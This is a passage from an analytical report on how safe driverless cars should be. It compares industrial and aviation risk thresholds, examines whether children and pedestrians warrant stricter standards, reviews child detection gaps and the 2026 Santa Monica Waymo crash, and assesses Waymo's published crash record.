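| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million to 3 billion miles |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 to 300 million miles |
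| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 to 30 million miles |
| ASIL D, each safety goal | below 1 in 100 million | 3 billion miles |
| ASIL B and C, each safety goal | below 1 in 10 million | 300 million miles |

The SIL rows are for systems that work continuously or that operators call on often. IEC 61508 has a separate scale, based on failures per demand, for systems that rarely have to act.

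The US road death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that equals 33 deaths per 100 million vehicle hours, or one every 3 million hours. This is about 330 times the aviation figure, a gap of 2.5 nines per hour. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. At one death per billion hours, about 110 people would have died on the roads that year instead of 36,640.

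This comparison makes aircraft look too good, because the aviation figure applies to only one failure condition. All 100 conditions together may add up to one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three. The road figure also includes every cause of death, while the aviation target leaves out pilots' mistakes. On the other hand, one catastrophic failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. A company's promise of "aviation-grade" safety in its cars therefore means very little unless the company specifies which failures it is counting.

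For driverless cars, the larger problem is that none of these targets cover mistakes by the trained model that interprets what the sensors detect. The failure rates in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply to random hardware faults, such as a chip that burns out. Both standards address design errors, including software bugs, by requiring more rigorous development and testing at higher safety levels, and aircraft regulators likewise assign no failure probability to software. But a car with no hardware faults or software bugs can still mistake a child in a dark coat for a shadow because its trained model isn't good enough. Such a car could meet ASIL D, with fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 3 billion miles, and still misjudge a pedestrian every thousand miles.

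Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) credits ISO 26262 with a method for controlling risk from faults, but leaves estimating the risk from functional insufficiencies to future research, partly because records of human driving may not reflect the situations that automated cars create. ISO 21448 covers these insufficiencies but sets no universal rate for them, so developers have to derive one from a benchmark of their choice, using methods such as GAMAB or positive risk balance.

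### One city under several rules

Suppose that robotaxis do all the driving in a city of a million people. They cover 10 billion miles a year at 30 miles an hour, which is 10,000 miles per person, close to the US average. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone faces the same risk and each fatal event kills one person. The table shows how many deaths each rule would permit, with the decimal score in nines per mile.

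| Rule | Deaths a year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Decimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance against the 2025 US average | fewer than 110 | 1.10 | 7.96 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 100 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| GAMAB, with British roads as the existing system | 46 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Aviation target, all failure conditions together | 33 | 0.33 | 8.5 |
| MEM | 10 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
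| Aviation target, one failure condition | 0.33 | 0.0033 | 10.5 |

The permitted rates differ by a factor of about 330, or about 110 without the aviation rows, which count a different kind of event. Both figures are far larger than the differences between human yardsticks, most of which are less than a factor of 10.

The risk on American roads today, with human drivers, slightly exceeds HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. A machine that only matched the average American driver would therefore be near the limit of what HSE would tolerate from a factory. HSE never meant the limit for road traffic, but the comparison explains why people who approach the question from industrial safety find "as good as a human driver" a weak promise.

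The ranking also depends on the size of the fleet. If robotaxis did only a tenth of the city's driving, positive risk balance would permit about 11 deaths a year, and MEM would still permit 10. MEM would also permit 10 deaths a year for a trial fleet driving 10 million miles a year, which is about 90 times the human rate per mile. Limits on annual risk per person are strict for a technology that everybody uses but much too loose for a small pilot. HSE partly avoids this problem by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person in defined circumstances, who could live on the fleet's busiest street, instead of averaging over the whole city.

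The table gives no rates for ALARP and cost-benefit analysis because they are used to decide whether to make the next safety improvement. Suppose the fleet has 200,000 cars and has reduced deaths to 10 a year, and a better sensor would prevent three of them. At $13 million per death prevented, the sensor is worth $39 million a year, or $195 per car. Under cost-benefit analysis, the sensor is worth adding if it costs less than $195 per car per year. ALARP would require the operator to pay more, perhaps up to $585 if a regulator considered costs grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit. Positive risk balance alone would not require the sensor at any price, because the fleet is already about 11 times safer than human drivers.

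### The case against a single net figure

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as necessary but deny that it is sufficient. In their view, an acceptably safe automated vehicle has to meet six criteria together:

- a positive risk balance, measured against human driving in the same conditions and in cars with the same safety equipment
- as little risk transfer as possible, and none on balance onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups
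- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person, along with competent defensive driving
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk, or risk as low as reasonably practicable, in each separate behaviour of the car
- attention to ethics and fairness, including openness about crashes and clear responsibility for them

Koopman and Widen want automated cars compared with human-driven cars that have the same safety equipment, to avoid a problem they call risk subsidy. In their example, an automated fleet has 10% fewer deaths than average human driving, but only because its cars have automatic emergency braking. People driving the same cars would do better than the computer, so the automation causes extra deaths even though the fleet beats the average. Something like this may already have happened with driver-assistance systems. Koopman and Widen cite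 Noah Goodall's estimate that early adopters of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, although their cars still did much better than the US average.

Their argument about negligence rests on how courts treat people. A driver with 40 spotless years is still culpable for running a red light and hitting somebody, and saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide. They describe an imaginary fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. The fleet's overall record is excellent, but the manufacturer could have prevented the remaining deaths by making the vehicles obey the law.

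The fifth criterion reflects how regulators already work. Industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so some residual risk is acceptable if it is judged reasonable. American regulators apply this idea to particular defects through recalls, and seldom to a vehicle's overall crash rate. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, shows what this approach can miss by imagining a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous than they are now without anyone finding a defect to recall. A net figure would reveal the danger of this fleet but not of the one that rolls through stop signs, which is a good reason to use both tests.

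In the same essay Koopman expands the list to eight constraints. One of the new constraints limits harm per head of population, as MEM does. If robotaxis cut deaths per mile by 20% but their low fares raised total mileage by 30%, total deaths would rise by 4%. Koopman calls this approach "satisficing", a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. A car must meet the threshold for every constraint, however well it does on the others. Nobody may delay a car that meets them all just because it could be better.

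Most of the thresholds are verbal rather than numerical. Koopman asks for "no substantive increase" in risk to any identifiable group and for deviations from road rules to be "justifiable". Two regulators could apply these criteria to the same fleet and reach opposite decisions. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that road authorities want unambiguous results that they can explain to politicians and the public. European type-approval rules already require freedom from "unreasonable risk" and refer to a competent, careful driver, but the two researchers consider the work of quantifying such phrases unfinished. One small study they describe derived acceptable following distances on motorways from expert assessors' ratings of how people drove. Extending that to every kind of situation and to each country's driving habits would be a very large job. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that it is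 hard to tell whether a given car meets the criteria when one is in deaths per year, another in severe crashes and a third in an overall balance.

Koopman replies that a single number involves just as much judgement. To combine a pedestrian's death, a passenger's injury and a blocked fire engine into one score, somebody has to decide how much each counts, and the score hides that decision. HSE's experience supports him, since its limits came out of negotiation and it overrode them for gas. But according to a student's notes on a 2023 talk at MIT, Koopman himself said that automated vehicles should be 100 times better than human drivers, with one factor of ten for uncertainty about their performance and another for the redistribution of risk. In the imaginary city, that would mean about one death a year, the same as HSE's broadly acceptable level.

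Some of the criteria don't need a numerical threshold. An investigator can decide whether a car ran a red light without good reason by examining that event alone, much as a court would. The criteria on net harm and risk transfer do need one, because they concern rates. A regulator who doesn't state in advance how large an increase counts as "substantive" will have to decide after people have been hurt.

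## Do children and pedestrians call for a stricter standard?

Koopman and Widen want to limit risk transfer because a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among people with a special claim to protection. For robotaxis, the argument that pedestrians and children have such a claim rests on four premises:

1. Pedestrians have not consented to the risk.
2. They gain little from the service.
3. They can do little to protect themselves.
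4. Nobody can expect a young child to behave prudently in traffic.

An operator owes people on the street a stricter standard than it owes its passengers, and it owes children the strictest standard.

### Testing the premises

Pedestrians have consented to neither robotaxis nor human drivers, so their lack of consent can't show that a machine should be safer than the driver it replaces. It can support a stricter limit on the risk to pedestrians than on the risk to passengers, who choose to ride, much as Starr distinguished involuntary from voluntary risks.

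Driving can't require every individual's consent, because a single refusal would stop all traffic. It is justified instead by the permission elected governments give on everyone's behalf, and by the fact that most adults who face its risks as pedestrians also drive. These justifications apply poorly to a nine-year-old, who neither votes nor drives. Her parents can accept the risk of a ride for her, but they have no say over the cars that pass her on the street.

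A robotaxi makes pedestrians safer if it replaces a more dangerous driver, but if it replaces a bus trip or drives around empty, they have one more car to avoid. They may also bear extra risk from an immature system so that later road users will be safer, a trade-off Koopman and Widen call ethically controversial.

Some pedestrians can protect themselves better than others. An adult, for example, can wait at the kerb or cross at the lights. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) draws on the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances add or remove, rather than as a label for a group. The paper applies this idea to drivers of partly automated cars, but it also suits children on foot. The same child is much safer beside a crossing guard than between two stopped cars, and a machine can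 adjust its driving accordingly.

A driverless car also removes one kind of protection, because there is no driver for a pedestrian to make eye contact with. In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo car began to move off from a stop sign. Her father rushed forward with her stroller to block the car, which stopped about 13 feet away, as Maxwell reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (2026). He said the car had signaled that it was yielding, but he didn't wait to see whether it would. Waymo replied that the car had already stopped before he stepped in, but even if that is right, he could not tell that his daughter was safe.

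The premise about children's prudence is the hardest to dispute, and it mainly affects blame. A young child who runs into the road doesn't bear much of the fault for a crash, as an adult might, and an operator that knows children do this can plan for it. Koopman and Widen want fleets to do better than human drivers on all crashes as well as on those they cause, so that operators can't discount a collision by blaming the other party. They also expect a car to anticipate foreseeable mistakes, such as people crossing outside a crosswalk. This supports more cautious driving wherever children are likely to be, but a regulator can't use it to determine how many deaths are tolerable.

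### Equal weight and risk transfer

The main reply to the argument is that every life has equal weight, so the best policy is the one that leads to the least total harm. On this view, a special standard for some people can cause more deaths than it prevents. If $100 million could prevent either 20 passenger deaths or five child pedestrian deaths, spending it on the children would result in 15 more deaths. Physical vulnerability doesn't require a separate rule either, because the total already includes the extra injuries that people on foot suffer.

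The two views conflict when risk moves from one group to another. The invented figures below are annual deaths in a large city before and after robotaxis replace human drivers.

| Group | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in vehicles | 56 | 23 |
| Children in vehicles | 4 | 2 |
| Adults on foot or cycling | 36 | 27 |
| Children on foot | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** |

Total deaths fall by 40%, so the fleet has a positive risk balance. But deaths among children rise from 8 to 10, because four more die on foot and only two fewer die in vehicles.

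Giving children's lives extra weight would not easily change the conclusion that the fleet does more good than harm. Adult deaths fall by 42 and child deaths rise by two, so a child's death would have to count for more than 21 times an adult's before the fleet did net harm. Anyone who rejects this fleet needs a different kind of rule, one that forbids making a group worse off however much others gain.

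Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report, which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also cite Britain's Law Commission, which advised in 2022 against transferring risk to vulnerable groups. They quote Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which he thinks "may not be acceptable" even though it would save 900 lives overall.

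Much of Koopman and Widen's case is a prediction that the public would reject such a trade, which doesn't show that the trade is wrong. The moral objection is that the additional children who die gain nothing from the adults' survival. But if a regulator banned the fleet, the adults it would have saved could object that they would die to protect a much smaller number of children.

A rule against making any group worse off also depends on how regulators define the groups. In the table, robotaxis make children safer in vehicles and less safe on foot. If the groups are narrow enough, almost any change will make at least one of them worse off.

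But regulators usually have more than two options. Suppose the same fleet slowed down near schools, and child pedestrian deaths fell from eight to three. This version would be better on both views as long as slowing down caused fewer than five deaths elsewhere and left no other group worse off than under human drivers.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) used 683 simulated traffic scenarios to compare planning software that minimised only the car's own risk with software that weighed everybody's. Weighing everybody's risk raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Software that considered only the other road users did worst overall, because it put too much risk on the car. The scenarios covered junctions, merging and a highway, and the other road users did not react to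 the car, so the percentages may not apply to a street outside a school.

Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule for the rare case in which the car predicts that it will hurt somebody whatever it does. The car may try to reduce the harm, but it must not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. For example, it could not run over a pedestrian to keep its passengers from hitting a tree.

Regulators would struggle to enforce any rule about children by counting deaths. Human driving in the US results in one child pedestrian death in about 19 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current mileage, would kill one child on foot about every 95 years. Even if the rate doubled, regulators would need decades to notice. They therefore need evidence from earlier in the chain of events, starting with whether the machine detects children at all.

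### Why children are harder to detect

A child takes up less of a camera image than an adult at the same distance. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a collection of images for testing pedestrian detection, calculates that at the distance where automatic emergency braking has to begin, a child about 100 cm tall would be only 12 to 23 pixels high, depending on the sensor.

Parked cars can hide a small child completely, while an adult's head may still show above the roof. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulates European safety tests, including one in which a pedestrian walks out from behind parked vehicles and one with a child, whose height makes detection harder.

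Detectors are also more likely to miss pedestrians who are partly hidden, especially when the lower body is hidden, which is the part a parked car is most likely to cover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from European cities. At one setting of the most accurate detector, the miss rate was about 7 percentage points higher for pedestrians with a hidden knee than for those with a visible one. The difference for a hidden eye was about 2 points.

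Children run, play and bend down to pick things up, as Brandao notes in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), so their outlines vary more than those of adults walking to work. Sudden movement also leaves the software less time to predict where a child will go.

Training data contain few children. Brandao points out that under-15s made up only 18% of France's population in 2018, and that school keeps many of them off the streets during working hours. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age in four collections of street images. Of these, 591 were children, or about 3%.

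Many pedestrian datasets don't record age. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) found no labels for children in two widely used sets of pedestrian videos, and *LTV-YOLO* (2026) reports the same gap in traditional datasets. Without those labels, a developer can't calculate how often its software misses children.

### Miss rates for children and adults

Brandao compared many older detection methods and found that 82% of them, including all 24 of the best performers, missed children more often than adults.

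Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight deep-learning detectors. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. A detector succeeded if the box it drew overlapped the correct box by more than half.

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN, lowest miss rate for adults | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
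| PRNet, highest miss rate for adults | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average by day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Average by night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

The detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults, an average gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Cascade RCNN detected adults well but missed children five times as often. The night figures are less certain, because the only dataset filmed entirely at night contained just 68 children.

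These tests used fairly easy cases. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the rates leave out children half hidden by parked cars. They suggest size as a likely reason children were missed more often, since both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. But that pattern can't separate the effect of size from that of scarce training data.

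Newer work partly supports these findings. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included versions of YOLOv12, a more recent detector, but did not compare children with adults. They cite earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, a smaller ratio than Li and colleagues found. In their own tests, detectors did worse on pedestrians seen from the side, as people crossing the road usually are.

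Aly and ElAarag trained YOLOv12, for use in traffic signals, to recognise children, elderly people and people with disabilities, but it still missed about 26% of them. Some of those misses may be people the model detected but misclassified. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the age gap well, but the gap's size in current detectors is uncertain.

These figures don't measure how often a robotaxi overlooks children, because the researchers tested single camera images. A robotaxi such as Waymo's combines cameras with radar and laser sensors and gets many chances to detect the same person. Misses in successive images are not independent, because a child who is small or half hidden in one image probably will be in the next. If they were independent, five images would reduce the average miss rates in Li and colleagues' study to about 1.6% for children and 0.08% for adults, and detectors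 would then miss children about 20 times as often as adults.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

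It was about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, and the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her near its right headlight.

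She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need transport to hospital. The car stopped almost immediately, and a Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911.

The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was within the limit when it braked. The girl came from the car's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its path, and a slightly slower car might have missed her.

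Waymo presented the crash as evidence of its system's benefits in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, the car would produce that difference by starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds before the human. The claim is therefore plausible, although The Robot Report noted that it was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

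Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the girl appeared, with the car already travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going slower past a line of cars outside a school, though many drivers would have been going faster. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey school-zone limits that many people ignore, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

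NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the girl appeared, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, citing video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because double parking outside a school is a stronger sign than a queue that children may be getting out.

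The regulator also asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how its cars detect and classify children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. The last figure would measure exposure, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account. Separately, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

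### Slowing down before a child appears

A simplified example shows how much the speed beforehand matters. A child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The impact speed is:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

Here v is the initial speed, a the braking rate, d the distance to the child and t the reaction time. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the car travels 2.3 metres before it starts to brake. It then has 2.7 metres left to brake and hits the child at about 10 mph. If its initial speed is 10 mph, it stops in just under 3 metres.

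| Initial speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | stops before her |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | 4 mph |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 10 mph |
| 20 mph | 8.4 m | 15 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 23 mph |

At 17 mph, the car could avoid this child only by cutting its reaction time from 0.3 seconds to a little over 0.1. It could also avoid the child by approaching at 14.5 mph instead. At 25 mph, it would hit the child at about 17 mph even if it reacted instantly. A human driver who takes a full second to react but approaches at 10 mph would hit the child at about 8 mph, more gently than the car would from an approach at 17 mph.

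The same physics applies to the Santa Monica crash. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and 17² − 6² is 253, the square of 15.9. A car going 15.9 mph or less when the girl appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her, if it had reacted and braked equally well. The speed limit had been 15 mph until 40 feet before the crash site.

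Driving 100 metres past a school at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. But driving at 10 mph past every parked car in a city would make a five-mile trip take half an hour, so the software needs to identify the places and times that justify slowing down.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, use a crosswalk with poor visibility to illustrate the trade-off between pedestrian safety and traffic flow. They point out that people settle this trade-off case by case, while a company has to set a policy for all its vehicles. The 18 experts they interviewed consistently put safety first, although the study's detailed case involved overtaking a cyclist, not passing a school.

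A test that begins when the child appears can't assess that policy, because it takes the approach speed as given. A standard for children would also have to cover how fast a car may approach places where a child could step out unseen. Both sides of the ethical argument can support such a rule where it delays the car by only seconds and doesn't move the danger elsewhere. Under ALARP, an operator that refused to slow down near a school would have to show that a nine-second delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided. That would be hard to show at drop-off time, though much easier at midnight.

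## How safe have driverless cars been around pedestrians?

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel didn't brake in time. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down self-driving programmes. In the other, in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman down the street.

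Both victims were on foot, but two crashes are too few to estimate how often these cars hurt pedestrians. An estimate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven, and Waymo is the only company that has published enough data on both.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's data cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with no human driver in the vehicle in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in those areas, and 82% fewer with any injury. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark.

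The table also gives decimal scores in nines per mile. The totals for serious injuries and all injuries can be calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, one per | Waymo's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 90 million miles | 7.96 | 6.7 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 1.5 million miles | 6.2 | 5.4 |
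| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 39 million miles | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 30 million miles | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 34 million miles | 7.5 | 6.8 |

For serious injuries, Waymo scores just under eight nines per mile, compared with six for human drivers. Waymo's score is based on only three crashes. It would have been 8.1 with two crashes and 7.8 with four.

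Waymo's cars did better around pedestrians than overall. Nearly half of their injury crashes, 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where the reduction was only 48%. In most of these, another driver probably rear-ended the Waymo car. In an earlier part of the record, Teoh and his co-authors found 13 such crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead.

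### What the comparison counts

Waymo bases its crash counts on the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts a crash regardless of who caused it, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a stationary robotaxi and gets hurt, Waymo counts that as an injury crash.

Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. If a pedestrian falls while jumping out of a car's way, neither Waymo's count nor the human benchmark includes the injury. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by the time it publishes, so the count of three could rise.

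The comparison covers only surface streets in the five areas where Waymo has driven the most. It excludes Dallas and Houston, where Waymo began carrying riders in February 2026, and Nashville, where Waymo also operates.

The estimate of 93 crashes for human drivers includes Waymo's allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that allowance, the estimate would be about 63, and Waymo's reduction would be 89% instead of 93%.

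Waymo's pedestrian result has changed little as its cars have driven more miles. Its *New Study* summarises a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered the first 56.7 million miles. The paper reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with injured cyclists and with injured motorcyclists. Serious-injury crashes were down 85%, though Waymo warned that this was based on few events. By March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) put the pedestrian reduction at 93%, so the early result was probably not luck. But Waymo used much the same method each time, so any error in its human benchmark would have carried over.

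### Insurance claims and an outside study

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re's study with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and airbags explain little of the difference. These percentages cover all claimants, not just pedestrians, and Waymo employees helped write the study.

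The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, employs Teoh and his co-authors and paid for their study. They had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of them had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such comparisons. But they chose their own method and judged each crash themselves.

Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count. They read written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous brand. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

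Teoh and colleagues found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reports a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82%, but from higher rates. It gives 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, compared with 0.28 and 1.49 in the Teoh study. The 81% figure excludes seven Waymo crashes with unknown injury severity. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would still be about 72%.

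The study provides much less evidence about pedestrians. It includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the data are compatible with anything from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers to 69% more. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, compared with 2.5 expected for human drivers. That shows no sign of an advantage, but the numbers are just as small.

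The study's data on human drivers can still be used to test Waymo's larger record. Human drivers in these urban areas had 18,723 police-reported crashes with pedestrians in 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about 23 in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, a quarter of Waymo's estimate of 93. Waymo's seven would then be 69% fewer.

This comparison is harsh on Waymo because the human rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk, while Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts. The human rate also isn't adjusted for unreported crashes, and Waymo's seven may include injuries that a human driver would never have reported. Waymo therefore does better around pedestrians even against a much lower benchmark, but how much better depends heavily on which benchmark is right.

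### Objections to the record

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, said in January 2026 that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of the safety of automated cars. Zipper (2026) collects this and several other criticisms in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data, and anyone can download the files and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's complaint.

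Outside researchers still depend on what companies write about their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash descriptions that all operators file with NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the form indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. Based on the written descriptions, the model classified only seven of the 26 that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how operators frame their accounts.

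Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Philip Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo responds that it tests each release before use, that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, and that recent miles dominate the total. The last point is correct, because more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026.

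The fleet's size also limits how long a very bad software update could go unnoticed. At 4 million miles a week, average human drivers would injure a pedestrian about 1.4 times a week by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars have done so about once every ten weeks. If an update made the cars only as safe as average drivers, the increase in injuries would be clear within a month or two. But an update that doubled Waymo's own rate could go unnoticed for many months, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

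Waymo's driverless cars can get help from remote staff. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its car safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Waymo points to an audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. But the audit doesn't show how much the cars rely on that help, and the crash record is no guide to what would happen if Waymo had fewer helpers per car or if they couldn't keep up. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections, and Cummings suspects that remote operations played a part.

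A crash can injure fewer people when the robotaxi is empty. Koopman expects robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because they carry an average of 0.5 people, compared with 1.5 in a taxi, including the driver. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% of a sample of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the share rose to 44%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap.

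Waymo's injury rate could be lower partly because its cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. The objection matters little for pedestrians, since an empty car hurts a person on foot as badly as a full one. It matters more for Waymo's statement that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, which depends on the assumption that people would otherwise have driven the same miles, including the empty ones. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, but nobody knows whether they would have driven as many empty miles.

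Waymo's cars have driven mostly in easy conditions. Waymo acknowledges that the five areas have no significant snowfall. Its human benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is fair there, but it can't be extended to a winter in Boston. Liu adds that the cars have driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

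Some of Waymo's advantage may come from driving on slower streets, but slow city streets usually have more people on foot. Nobody can separate the two effects without mileage for each speed limit.

### Deaths and children

Fatal crashes are too rare to tell from Waymo's record whether its cars are involved in them more or less often than human drivers. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this rate is higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles.

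However, his comparison mixes units by setting one fleet's fatal crashes against the national death rate. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison, with 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes on surface streets in Waymo's cities, or one for every 45 million miles. Waymo's rate at the time was one for every 64 million miles, which looks better than the human rate, not worse. But a third fatal crash would have brought Waymo to one for every 42 million miles, slightly worse than the human rate.

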